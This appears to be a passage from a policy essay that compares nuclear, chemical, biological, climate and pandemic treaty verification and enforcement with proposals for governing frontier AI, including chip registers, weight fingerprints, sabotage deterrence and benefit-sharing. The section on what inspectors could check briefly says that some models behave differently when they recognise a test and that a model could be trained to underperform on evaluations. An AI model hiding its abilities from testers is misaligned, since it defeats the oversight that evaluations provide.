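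Inspectors also depend on continued access. The IAEA (2025) stopped its verification work in Iran when the attacks of June 2025 began. Russia halted inspections under New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the US, in August 2022. Both governments said they would keep to the treaty's limits, but each had lost an important means of checking the other.

### The same sums for chips

A register of AI chips would face a similar problem of scale. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, somewhat more than Sastry and colleagues assume for an H100. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take one chip 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds. If 1% of 100,000 chips goes missing, the 1,000 missing chips need about eight years for the run. If 1% of ten million goes missing, they need about a month. The last column assumes that training becomes three times as efficient each year, at the low end of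 recent estimates:

| Chips in the register | Missing chips (1%) | Time for a run of 10²⁶ operations | Time for the same result with methods three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 7.9 years | 3.5 months |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 9.5 months | 11 days |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 29 days | 1 day |

A register of AI chips that is 99% complete would be good enough for one company's data centre but not for the whole world, since Nvidia alone sells millions of these chips a year. To keep the number missing down to 1,000 out of ten million, inspectors could lose track of no more than one chip in 10,000.

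That standard is strict, but chips are easier to account for than plutonium in solution. They are separate objects, like fuel rods, so inspectors can count them without the measurement error that limits how precisely they can account for a solution. Chips go unaccounted for because someone scraps, resells, steals or never registers them, and better record-keeping can reduce all of these.

Inspectors could check a random sample of registered chips instead of every one. If 1% of the registered chips are gone, checking 230 entries at random gives a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip, however large the register. If only one in 10,000 is gone, the same chance takes about 23,000 checks, which is a lot of work but feasible. Sampling cannot reveal chips that nobody registered. To find those, inspectors would need chipmakers' production records and, as in the nuclear case, intelligence.

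The missile treaties between the US and the Soviet Union, later Russia, may be a closer model for verifying an AI agreement than plutonium accounting. Under several of them, each side declared where its missiles were, and the other checked by simple counting and measuring, in 10 to 28 inspections a year. Serial numbers made it harder to pass off one missile as another. The treaties left the search for hidden missiles to satellites and other intelligence. Hidden chips would be harder to find this way because a lorry can carry thousands of them, but a large cluster needs electricity and cooling that outsiders may notice.

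### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors and no formal verification process. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares it with four other security agreements. The convention relies on members' promises and on information they volunteer. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran a large biological weapons programme until defectors exposed it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and no inspectorate had the right to investigate.

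Biology makes verification hard. The Biological Weapons Convention bans purposes rather than substances, so a laboratory may grow a dangerous microbe for a vaccine but not for a weapon, and both uses require the same equipment. Because microbes multiply, nobody could define a significant quantity. A state could also destroy its stock before a visit and grow a new one afterwards.

Commercial secrecy also made verification harder. Wasil and colleagues note that the US rejected a proposed system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information. In 2001 the US government also argued that the system would not catch cheats. But states have accepted inspections of the chemical industry, which is also dual-use and has trade secrets, under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors at chemical plants have production lines and tonnes of known substances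 to check. This difference suggests that biological verification failed partly because inspectors would have had so little to measure, not only because companies objected.

Inspectors of AI would have to deal with both model weights, which can be copied as easily as microbes multiply, and data centres, which, like chemical plants, contain equipment that can be counted.

### Inventories that tolerate mistakes

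Checks on greenhouse-gas reporting are much looser. Governments usually estimate emissions rather than measure them at each chimney. They multiply the amount of an activity by an emission factor, the amount of gas that each unit of the activity typically releases. If power stations burn 10 million tonnes of coal, and each tonne produces 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the government records 24 million tonnes of emissions. Under the Paris Agreement, states report every two years, with some flexibility for poorer countries. Teams of experts from other countries then review the data and methods, ask questions and recommend improvements, but they cannot punish states.

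Carbon dioxide from fuel is fairly easy to estimate, because companies trade fuel and governments tax it, so reviewers can compare several sets of records. Estimates of methane leaks and changes in forests are much less certain. Even fuel statistics can be badly wrong. In 2015 China raised its figures for coal use in some past years by as much as 17%. Atmospheric measurements provide a further check. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas that the Montreal Protocol had phased out, were rising again, and researchers later used measurements from monitoring stations to trace much of the increase to eastern China.

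The world can tolerate these errors because climate change depends on total emissions over decades. A state that hides 5% of its emissions for a year gains no decisive advantage, and its next report can correct the figure. Similar reports could help monitor the slow social harms of AI, such as algorithmic discrimination, where regulators could publish statistics and improve them over time. They would be far too weak to verify a limit on training frontier models, since one hidden training run could break it.

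### What researchers propose for AI

Baker considers only rules on training models with large numbers of specialised chips. He builds on a scheme by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, which works roughly as follows:

1. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model weights it is working on. This is a short number calculated from the weights, and nobody can reconstruct the weights from it.
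2. The developer keeps a record of how it trained the model.
3. Inspectors read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips.
4. They repeat short stretches of the declared training on computers that both sides trust, and see whether the fingerprints match.

A developer who had secretly trained something else on those chips could not account for some of the fingerprints. The inspectors would not need to take the weights away, which matters because a stolen frontier model is very valuable.

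Baker argues that, with enough preparation, each main obstacle to verifying an AI agreement would be no worse than one that nuclear negotiators overcame. AI companies may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the US and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. He roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspections would be no more than what states accept for the IAEA, which spent about $150 million on verification in 2022. The estimate covers only data centres and assumes that developers couldn't use ordinary chips to get round the rules. If they could link gaming chips into useful clusters, inspectors would have far more places to visit.

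Baker also finds that the strongest version of each kind of nuclear verification has had no known major failure. This is encouraging, but states made only a few known attempts at serious cheating under those systems, and undiscovered violations would not appear in the record. The strong systems also came after weaker ones, and it took Iraq's near success at cheating to produce the Additional Protocol. Baker expects states to accept less intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons as long as they consider AI less urgent.

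Krawec takes the IAEA apart instead of asking whether to copy it. She lists 24 tools that its analysts use to evaluate states and looks for an AI counterpart to each, considering the technology, the institutions, the politics and the time required. Three examples show the range of her ratings:

| IAEA tool | Counterpart for AI | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources | Public database of model releases, research papers, leaks and chip shipments | High |
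| Voluntary reports by states | Developers disclose computing power, misuse and test results | Medium |
| Itemised list of nuclear material at a facility | Confidential list of all hardware in a data centre | Low |

An independent group could build the database without anyone's permission. It need not be expensive, since analysts at the IAEA spend between five minutes and an hour a day checking what the software has collected for their countries. The hardware lists are technically simple to make, but they get a low rating because no existing authority could demand them.

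The ratings measure how easily someone could introduce a tool rather than how much it would prove, and the easier a tool is to introduce, the less it tends to prove. The IAEA uses open sources mainly to test whether a state's declarations are consistent with other evidence. Without declarations, analysts could use a database of news and shipping data to raise suspicions, but they would have few claims to check against it. The database would still be worth building first, because analysts would then have years of records to compare with the first hardware lists.

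Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global register that would follow each advanced chip from the factory through every later owner, with checks on buyers and on the chip's location after sale. One way to check location is to time a chip's reply to a trusted server. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A slower reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because the network may be busy.

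Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose building limits into the chips. A chip might stop working unless its owner regularly renewed a licence, or might exchange data at full speed only with a fixed group of other chips, too few for a frontier training run. They concede that not all of this is ready to use, particularly the hardware changes. Nor would these changes affect the millions of chips that companies have already bought, unless a software update could add the limits. Other recent proposals that Krawec reviews combine tamper-proof chips with on-site human inspectors and digital signatures that protect the data from forgery. This combination resembles the IAEA's practice of never relying on one method.

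### What inspectors could and could not check

Hardware is the easiest part to verify. With access and a good register, inspectors could count declared chips using existing methods. Checking a large training run is harder but looks achievable if Shavit's scheme or something similar works in practice, which nobody has yet shown in a frontier data centre whose owner is trying to cheat. Inspectors would also have to tell training from ordinary use. The two are becoming more alike because developers now train models partly by having them produce huge numbers of trial answers, which can look much like serving customers.

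Present methods cannot measure a model's full abilities. A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but a model that fails the test may still be able to do it. The testers may have asked in the wrong way, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. By contrast, any competent laboratory that measures a sample of highly enriched uranium will get the same result. Baker gives the example of a possible rule that training should stop once a model reaches a certain score for skill at cyberattacks. Inspectors could check the score, but they could not rule out that the developer had trained the model to do badly on that test. For similar reasons, Al Ramiah and colleagues want computing power, rather than test results, to trigger their proposed pause.

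Changes made to a model after testing are even harder to verify. A fingerprint of the model's weights could confirm that the model on an inspected server is the one that testers examined. But any change to the weights, even a harmless one, produces a new fingerprint, so a model that is updated every few weeks would need constant retesting. Inspectors would also have no evidence about copies kept elsewhere. Removing a model's safeguards can take as little as one chip, so no register would show that it had happened.

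The timeliness goal is easier to meet for chips than for model weights. If 100,000 chips disappear, inspectors have about a month before the new owner can finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so monthly checks might just be enough. If someone copies the weights of a finished model, it can be running elsewhere within hours. Negotiators could therefore write a limit on large training runs that inspectors have some hope of checking in time, but a limit on how people use a finished model would depend mostly on developers guarding the weights.

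## Enforcing an agreement against those who break it

Inspections deter cheating only if a penalty follows discovery. Suppose a breach is worth 10 to a state, inspectors have a 90% chance of catching it, and the penalty is a loss of 5. The state gains 10 and expects to lose 4.5, so it cheats. It would still cheat if inspectors were certain to catch it, because it would lose only 5.

### The route through the Security Council

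The IAEA looks for breaches but leaves serious penalties to others. The route from one to the other has four steps:

1. Inspectors report a problem to the IAEA's board of governors, on which 35 states sit.
2. The board votes on whether the state has broken its safeguards agreement. Diplomats call such a finding non-compliance.
3. The board reports the finding to the UN Security Council.
4. The Council decides what to do. Sanctions that bind all states need nine of its 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the UK and the US) can veto them.

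Under the IAEA's statute, the board "shall" report non-compliance, but in practice the board chooses when to do so, as ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) points out. The agency itself can do little more than withdraw technical help and suspend a member's rights.

This route worked against Iran in 2006. The board reported Iran for failing to cooperate with an investigation, and the Council ordered it to stop some of its nuclear work. When Iran refused, the Council imposed several rounds of sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, Wasil (2024) credits the sanctions with starting the negotiations that led to the nuclear agreement of 2015.

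Sanctions can also fail when nobody vetoes them. The Council voted unanimously to sanction North Korea after its first nuclear test in 2006 and tightened the sanctions for a decade, but North Korea kept building nuclear weapons. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a way around the veto, known as snapback. If a party to the agreement complained that Iran had seriously broken it, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, so no permanent member could use its veto to protect Iran. France, Germany and the UK used this clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Snapback can restore sanctions in law, but it cannot make a great power apply them. *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security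 Council* (Kossaify, 2026) reports that China and Russia deny that the committee in charge of the sanctions is legitimate and have blocked its work.

### Iran from 2025 to 2026

The current case against Iran began with uranium traces at places it had never declared. On 12 June 2025, after years without a satisfactory explanation, the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance. Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the US struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but Iran declared that agreement void on 20 November. These dates come from an IAEA report, which Tabnak published in Persian as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

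The board put off the referral to the Council three times. On 28 February 2026 the US and Israel went to war with Iran again and hit more nuclear sites. The two sides reached a ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June, but the memorandum soon broke down over control of the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). On 9 September the board referred Iran to the Council. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* gives the vote as 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight states abstaining. Russia and China can veto any new sanctions.

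The IAEA estimates that before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors have been unable to account for this uranium for about 18 months. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms are still at one site. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reported that in November the agency noted regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan, where it thinks Iran stores highly enriched uranium. Inspectors still have access to the Bushehr power plant.

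By early December the US was blockading Iran's ports. Iran called its seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable, and President Trump said that new Israeli strikes would "make sense", according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. A bill to leave the NPT is before Iran's parliament, according to Al-Sharif's *Trump’s ‘no war, no peace’ strategy on Iran has run its course*. The treaty allows a member to leave on three months' notice.

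Almost 15 months passed between the finding and the referral. That would be far too slow for AI, where a forbidden training run might take only a month. An AI agreement would need penalties that, like snapback sanctions, start automatically unless its members vote to stop them.

### Opposite lessons from the same case

Trump concludes that force works, and said in November that he would bomb Iran again because "long term, it's the only answer". Some evidence supports him. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three main enrichment plants, which years of resolutions had not closed, and Grossi told the Security Council in October that remote monitoring had found no sign of rebuilding.

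Grossi draws the opposite conclusion, telling the Council that only diplomacy backed by inspections can prevent proliferation in the long term, according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*. The attacks reduced what Iran could produce, but they also made the IAEA lose track of what Iran already had. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* reported that Iran, Russia and China now say full inspections can resume only after the attacks and threats end. The Western governments reply that no state may suspend its safeguards agreement on its own.

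The National reported that Iran also accused Grossi of giving Israel an excuse to attack, because he had said repeatedly shortly before the war that he could not be sure the programme was peaceful. Israel might well have attacked anyway. But a government deciding whether to admit inspectors will notice that their findings can be used to justify a war, and a list of declared data centres could also be used as a list of targets.

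Miles Brundage, writing during the bombing of Iran, took the case as a warning about the limits of inspections. The IAEA had access and a reputation for neutrality, and hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions, but this did not prevent war. Brundage argues that an inspectorate can establish facts but cannot settle what to do when a state refuses to follow the rules. He also describes a "last mile" problem, in which inspectors could measure enrichment but the US and Israel still disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. With AI, inspectors might confirm the size of a data centre and still miss that a company had switched off an important safety feature. Brundage still favours an IAEA for AI, and he thinks the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran might have prevented the war if it had survived.

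Wasil reaches a similar view but puts more weight on the great powers' changing policies. The 2015 agreement limited Iran's programme and opened it to extensive inspections, but the US withdrew in 2018 under a new president. His other two cases involve the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate. In 2021 it suspended some of Syria's rights as a member, but Russia protected Syria, its ally, from stronger measures in the Security Council. In 2024 the US accused Russia itself of using chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council and faced American sanctions, but the OPCW opened no official investigation.

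Wasil concludes that compliance varies with politics, so an AI agreement should aim to give researchers time to work on safety instead of trying to stop advanced AI permanently. This aim is sensible if researchers can use the time. It also lowers the standard for enforcement, since an agreement that lasts ten years may be enough. But an AI developer that breaks the agreement in its third year could do damage that no later penalty would reverse.

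### The failed treaty review of 2026

The NPT's members meet every five years to review the treaty, and they decide by consensus. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed outcome, the third failure in a row. The last draft contained a disputed paragraph saying Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegate said Iran had held the other members hostage, and the Iranian delegate answered that two countries with nuclear weapons had attacked his country, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

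Besides Iran, the five recognised nuclear powers were also an obstacle, removing calls for them to begin disarmament talks, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, had expired in February. States without nuclear weapons have less reason to help enforce the ban on acquiring them if the nuclear powers ignore their own obligation to negotiate disarmament.

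The treaty's obligations still apply, and the next review is due in 2031. The conference's president had called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), but no country has left the treaty because of it. The lesson for AI is to keep judgments about particular breaches out of meetings that need consensus, because the accused can block the verdict.

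### Penalties through trade

Countries can also punish through trade, which needs no Security Council vote. From 1990, the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals barred its members from importing the main ones from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 it also barred exports to those countries. Members later stopped importing products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, from those countries. Countries outside the treaty were exempt from these bans if they showed that they kept to its limits. By 2009 every UN member had joined.

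The bans made staying out of the agreement expensive and stopped companies from moving production to a country without limits. Substitutes and financial help for poorer countries also mattered.

In the earlier example of ten countries, a country that cut its emissions was 3 worse off, whatever the others did. Suppose each member of an agreement now imposes tariffs that cost an outsider 0.5. With five members, an outsider loses 2.5, which is less than it would lose by cutting its emissions, so it stays out. Once seven have joined, the loss is 3.5 and the rest have a reason to follow. The tariffs turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but someone still has to bring together the first seven.

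The economist William Nordhaus examined a scheme of this kind in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club would each maintain a minimum carbon price and charge the same small tariff on all imports from non-members. He modelled the world as 15 regions and tested tariffs from 0% to 10% and carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne. Without a tariff, no effective club was stable. At $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent brought in every region, but at $100 even a 10% tariff did not, because the cost of cutting emissions rises faster than the carbon price.

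In Nordhaus's model, small tariffs slightly benefit the members that charge them, so members have no reason to let offenders go unpunished. This is a big advantage over most sanctions, which also hurt those who impose them. But Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate with their own tariffs, and he wanted trade law changed to forbid retaliation. A large economy might retaliate anyway.

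In November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France suggested a trade penalty for AI. He argued that access to markets should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, a declaration that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, dpa-AFX reported. Compared with the two older schemes, it has a harsher penalty and an easier condition:

| | What members require | What outsiders lose |
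|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Limits on making and using listed chemicals | Trade with members in those chemicals and some products |
| Nordhaus's climate club | A minimum carbon price | A few per cent on all exports to members |
| Macron's proposal | Acceptance of security principles | Access to markets |

A company could accept the principles and keep its customers without changing anything it does, so the condition would have to include something outsiders can check, such as admitting evaluators or reporting large training runs.

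Even then, exclusion would work best against companies that need customers abroad. It would not affect a military laboratory, or a company that uses its best model only to build the next one. Customs officers cannot stop people from downloading a model the way they can stop a refrigerator at the border. And tariffs of a few per cent are unlikely to persuade a state that hopes to win a race to superintelligence, because it would give up far more by joining than a country that accepts a carbon price of $25.

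### The threat of sabotage

A great power can veto UN sanctions and may be able to afford tariffs. Its rivals might threaten to wreck the forbidden project instead. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, describe such threats in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War, and think it already describes the situation of the leading AI powers. Their argument has five parts:

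1. A state that built superintelligence first could dominate its rivals, or lose control of the system and endanger everyone.
2. Rivals would notice the attempt in time.
3. They could stop it, by tampering in secret at first, then by open cyberattacks and in the end by bombing data centres.
4. Each state knows this and expects its own attempt to fail.
5. No state therefore makes the attempt.

The two kinds of deterrence differ in important ways:

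| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance through AI |
| Time of the response | After the attack | Before the bid succeeds |
| Loss to the offender | Its cities | Its project |
| Needed for a credible threat | Weapons that survive a first strike | A way to reach the rival's computers, data centres or power supply |

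Sabotage has to be much more reliable than nuclear retaliation to deter an offender, because it inflicts a smaller loss. Let *V* be the value of success to the offender, *C* what it loses if the response comes, and *s* the chance of that response. The offender expects to gain from the forbidden act if (1 − *s*) × *V* is greater than *s* × *C*, so deterrence requires *s* to exceed *V* ÷ (*V* + *C*). If a nuclear attacker would lose ten times what it hopes to gain, a chance of retaliation of about 9% is enough. If an AI developer would lose only a tenth of what it hopes to gain, sabotage has to succeed about 91% of the time.

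Satellites can spot a large data centre under construction, but not a better algorithm inside it. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a state could miss a real breakthrough or attack over an imaginary one. Hendrycks and his colleagues rely on espionage to detect what satellites miss. A frontier project employs many people and uses ordinary computers and phones, which intelligence services are good at breaking into. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja add in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence does not require perfect information. This is a good answer for today's huge projects, but it will become weaker if falling compute requirements let a small, secretive team do the same work.

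The nuclear evidence on whether sabotage or force can stop a violator comes from Iran, where states attacked a programme before it could produce a bomb. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the US and Israel, broke about 1,000 centrifuges, and Iran soon installed more. The bombing of 2025 and 2026 did much more damage but left the uranium unaccounted for. Ruining one AI training run may delay the developer by only days unless the saboteur also reaches the saved copies of the model. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that rivals can strike again and move on to data centres and power supplies, and that building hidden or fortified data centres would take years. Sabotage could therefore plausibly delay a determined great power, but a 91% chance of stopping one permanently seems unachievable.

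Everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion. The nearest equivalent in *Superintelligence Strategy* is the point at which AI systems take over AI research and each generation quickly builds a better one, which developers are approaching gradually. A rival that waits for full automation before attacking may be too late, but if it attacks earlier, its target would be ordinary commercial research. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that the powers discuss in advance which actions would provoke which response. This would help, but they would first need to agree on how to measure automation, and companies can choose how they report it.

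**Keeping the conflict small.** The paper also proposes building data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one need not kill many people. But the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 did not stay limited. A second war began eight months later, Iran closed a major shipping route, and the US has spent $48.3 billion, by Al-Sharif's account. China, unlike Iran, could respond with nuclear weapons. That might keep both sides to covert cyberattacks, but it would also make a threat to bomb American or Chinese data centres hard to believe.

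Sabotage also conflicts with verification. The US and the Soviet Union could tell each other where their missile bases were partly because some of their weapons were on submarines that no first strike could reach. A state with a few large data centres has no such reserve. If it expects sabotage, it will want to hide them, but inspectors need it to declare them. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that inspections will reassure rivals and make attacks less likely, and this could happen if the inspections come first. States may well sabotage each other's AI projects regardless of any theory of deterrence, but sabotage is a weak basis for an agreement.

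### A company, a small state and a great power

A company is the easiest offender to punish, because its own government can fine it, close its data centres or prosecute its managers. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for providers of general-purpose models. For a company with sales of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion, a small sum if the company is valued at more than $1 trillion. An order to stop training or exclusion from a large market would be a harsher penalty. Foreign governments can exclude a company from their markets even when its own government protects it.

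A small state probably buys its chips abroad or rents computing power there, so the few countries that supply them can cut it off without Security Council approval. But the chips it already has would keep working, and a powerful ally could replace the lost supplies, as Russia's support for Syria suggests. Trade penalties can also work against a small state if the large economies apply them together.

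Neither method is likely to force the US or China to comply. Both countries can veto action in the Security Council, and each can retaliate against countries that punish it. If one side breaks the agreement, the other side's main remedy is to stop complying too. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, the US responded by no longer sharing its own data or allowing inspections.

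The game of two developers roughly shows when this remedy is enough. At a 5% risk of disaster, mutual caution was worth 5 to each developer, racing alone was worth 7.5, and racing together was worth 2.5 to each. If these payoffs build up evenly over time, a cheat comes out ahead only if its rival takes more than half of the period to notice and start racing too. At a 20% risk, racing alone is worth 0, so a cheat would be worse off even if nobody noticed. An agreement between great powers would therefore depend on fast detection and a shared belief in the danger, though detection might never be fast enough if a short head start could decide the race.

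## Sharing the benefits and the burdens

Penalties matter less if members gain from an agreement and would lose something by leaving it. Most states have no frontier AI developer. If they accepted a limit on who may build frontier models, they would give up an option they might want later, while American and Chinese companies kept their lead. Poorer and weaker states have faced similar requests over nuclear weapons, emissions and dangerous pathogens, and each time they have asked for something in return.

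### The plan for a United Nations monopoly

In early 1946 the US was the only country with atomic bombs. Its secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal how the world might control atomic energy. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer led the committee's consultants. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the committee's plan from drafting to failure.

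The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, finished in March, started from the view that inspections would not be enough. A history by Los Alamos National Laboratory mentions the fear that the people in charge would not know enough to recognise new threats. The report therefore proposed a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own the world's bomb-making materials, do its own research and carry out every dangerous activity itself. It would supply power stations with "denatured" fuel, which scientists wrongly believed nobody could use for weapons. Its plants would be spread across several countries so that no country would have a monopoly if the scheme collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil.

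President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the UN, largely because Congress would accept him. Baruch changed important parts of the plan, and a few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with his own.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who mines and refines uranium | The UN authority | Private industry, under licence or inspection | Each state |
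| Early steps | The US starts a phased handover once the authority exists | A survey of Soviet resources | All states destroy their bombs within three months |
| Response to cheating | Other states have plants of their own to fall back on | Swift punishment that no state can veto | Penalties under national law, with the veto kept |

Each government wanted the other to go first. Under Baruch's plan the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium before the US gave up anything. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviets had only two secrets to bargain with, how much uranium they had and how far their atomic research had progressed, and that Baruch was asking for both before the US decided whether to make a deal. Under Gromyko's plan the US would have destroyed its bombs with little way to check whether the Soviet Union was building any. In December 1946 ten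 members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the Baruch Plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

Boudreaux and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, whose study Hatz reviews, think the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They therefore warn against AI plans that lock in one country's lead. But Zaidi and Dafoe's evidence suggests that a fairer plan would have failed too. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in his country. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb. Many American officials also wanted to keep the bomb, as a counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe.

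They also expected to keep their monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and precision industry. Two senior science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. This overconfidence matters for AI because a leader that feels secure sees little reason to bargain away its lead, and by the time it feels less secure, its rival has less to gain from a deal.

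### What the nonproliferation treaty promised

Twenty years later the two superpowers shared an interest in keeping other states from getting nuclear weapons. The US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had expected that eight more states might have them by 1973, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. Serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965 and produced the NPT in 1968.

In return for agreeing not to acquire nuclear weapons, states have a recognised right to peaceful nuclear technology under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and members that can help them promise to do so. All members, including the five nuclear powers, also promise to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

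IAEA inspectors check that states without the bomb keep their side of the Nonproliferation Treaty, but the nuclear powers' promise to disarm has no deadline, inspector or penalty. The five nuclear powers can point out that the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Other members answer that all five are modernising their weapons and that China is adding to its stock. Those members lost much of their leverage in 1995, when they agreed to make the treaty permanent after its first 25 years. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

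Most members have stayed in the NPT despite resentment over disarmament, probably because they value having their neighbours give up the bomb too more than they value technical aid. Argentina and Brazil, for example, each had a nuclear programme that worried the other. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's plants, and both later joined the treaty.

An AI agreement would offer most states less of this reassurance. Argentina has little to fear from a Brazilian frontier model, and much more from an accident at an American or Chinese company. Restraint by the leading powers would therefore have to be a larger part of the bargain than it was in 1968. States without frontier developers would need verifiable limits and dates, because a promise to negotiate in good faith would be too vague.

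### Different duties and late payments

The 1992 climate convention gives states "common but differentiated responsibilities". Every state has a duty to act, but those that have emitted more and can afford more should do more. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 turned this into binding limits for industrialised countries only. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against joining a treaty that spared developing countries, and the US never ratified the protocol. Around 2006, China overtook the US as the largest emitter. The Paris Agreement kept the principle but asked every state to set a target.

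The Kyoto Protocol's fixed list of countries became outdated, and a list of AI powers would become outdated faster. A threshold based on what a developer does, such as the size of its training runs, would cover new competitors without a new treaty.

The climate bargain also included money for poorer countries. In 2009 rich countries promised to provide and mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020. By the OECD's count they reached $83 billion that year and passed the target only in 2022. Most of the public money came as loans, which count at full value even though the recipient has to repay them. In 2024 governments agreed on a new goal of $300 billion a year by 2035, far below the $1.3 trillion that developing countries had asked for.

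The Montreal Protocol handled payment better. Poorer countries got about ten more years to phase out the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and from 1991 a fund paid the agreed extra cost of switching to substitutes. An accountant can work out the cost of converting a refrigerator factory, but nobody could work out what a country loses by forgoing frontier AI, because the loss would depend on models it never built. Governments would have to negotiate the size of any AI payments, and climate finance shows how easily they can argue about what counts towards an agreed sum.

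### Samples in exchange for vaccines

In early 2007 Indonesia announced it was withholding bird flu samples from the WHO's laboratories. A foreign company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine, and Indonesia doubted that its own people could get such vaccines in a pandemic. In 2011 the WHO's members agreed on an influenza framework under which companies that use the shared samples commit vaccines, money or other benefits.

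The Pandemic Agreement of May 2025 would extend the idea to other diseases through Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS). Countries would quickly share samples of dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20% of its production of relevant vaccines, treatments and tests. At least half of that share would be donated, and the rest would be available at affordable prices. *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), a Rebel News article hostile to the agreement, describes these terms. If participating manufacturers made 500 million vaccine doses a month, the WHO could expect about 100 million, including at least 50 million free.

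The demand comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. WHO head Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus recalled in TARDE's *OMS alerta para urgência de tratado global sobre pandemias* that many countries waited for vaccines while others secured more than they needed.

A country that shares a pathogen has to trust that the benefits will follow, because it gives up the sample in the first days of an outbreak, gets the vaccine months later, and cannot take back a published sequence. The African Group has therefore proposed that states or regions keep control of their samples and data. The UA.News article *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post* reports that a manufacturer would need one contract with the country or a regional hub for access and another with the WHO for sharing benefits. This would protect the countries' leverage, but negotiating contracts during an outbreak could cause delays.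 Indonesia, speaking for a group of countries that want stronger guarantees, said they did not want to depend on charity.

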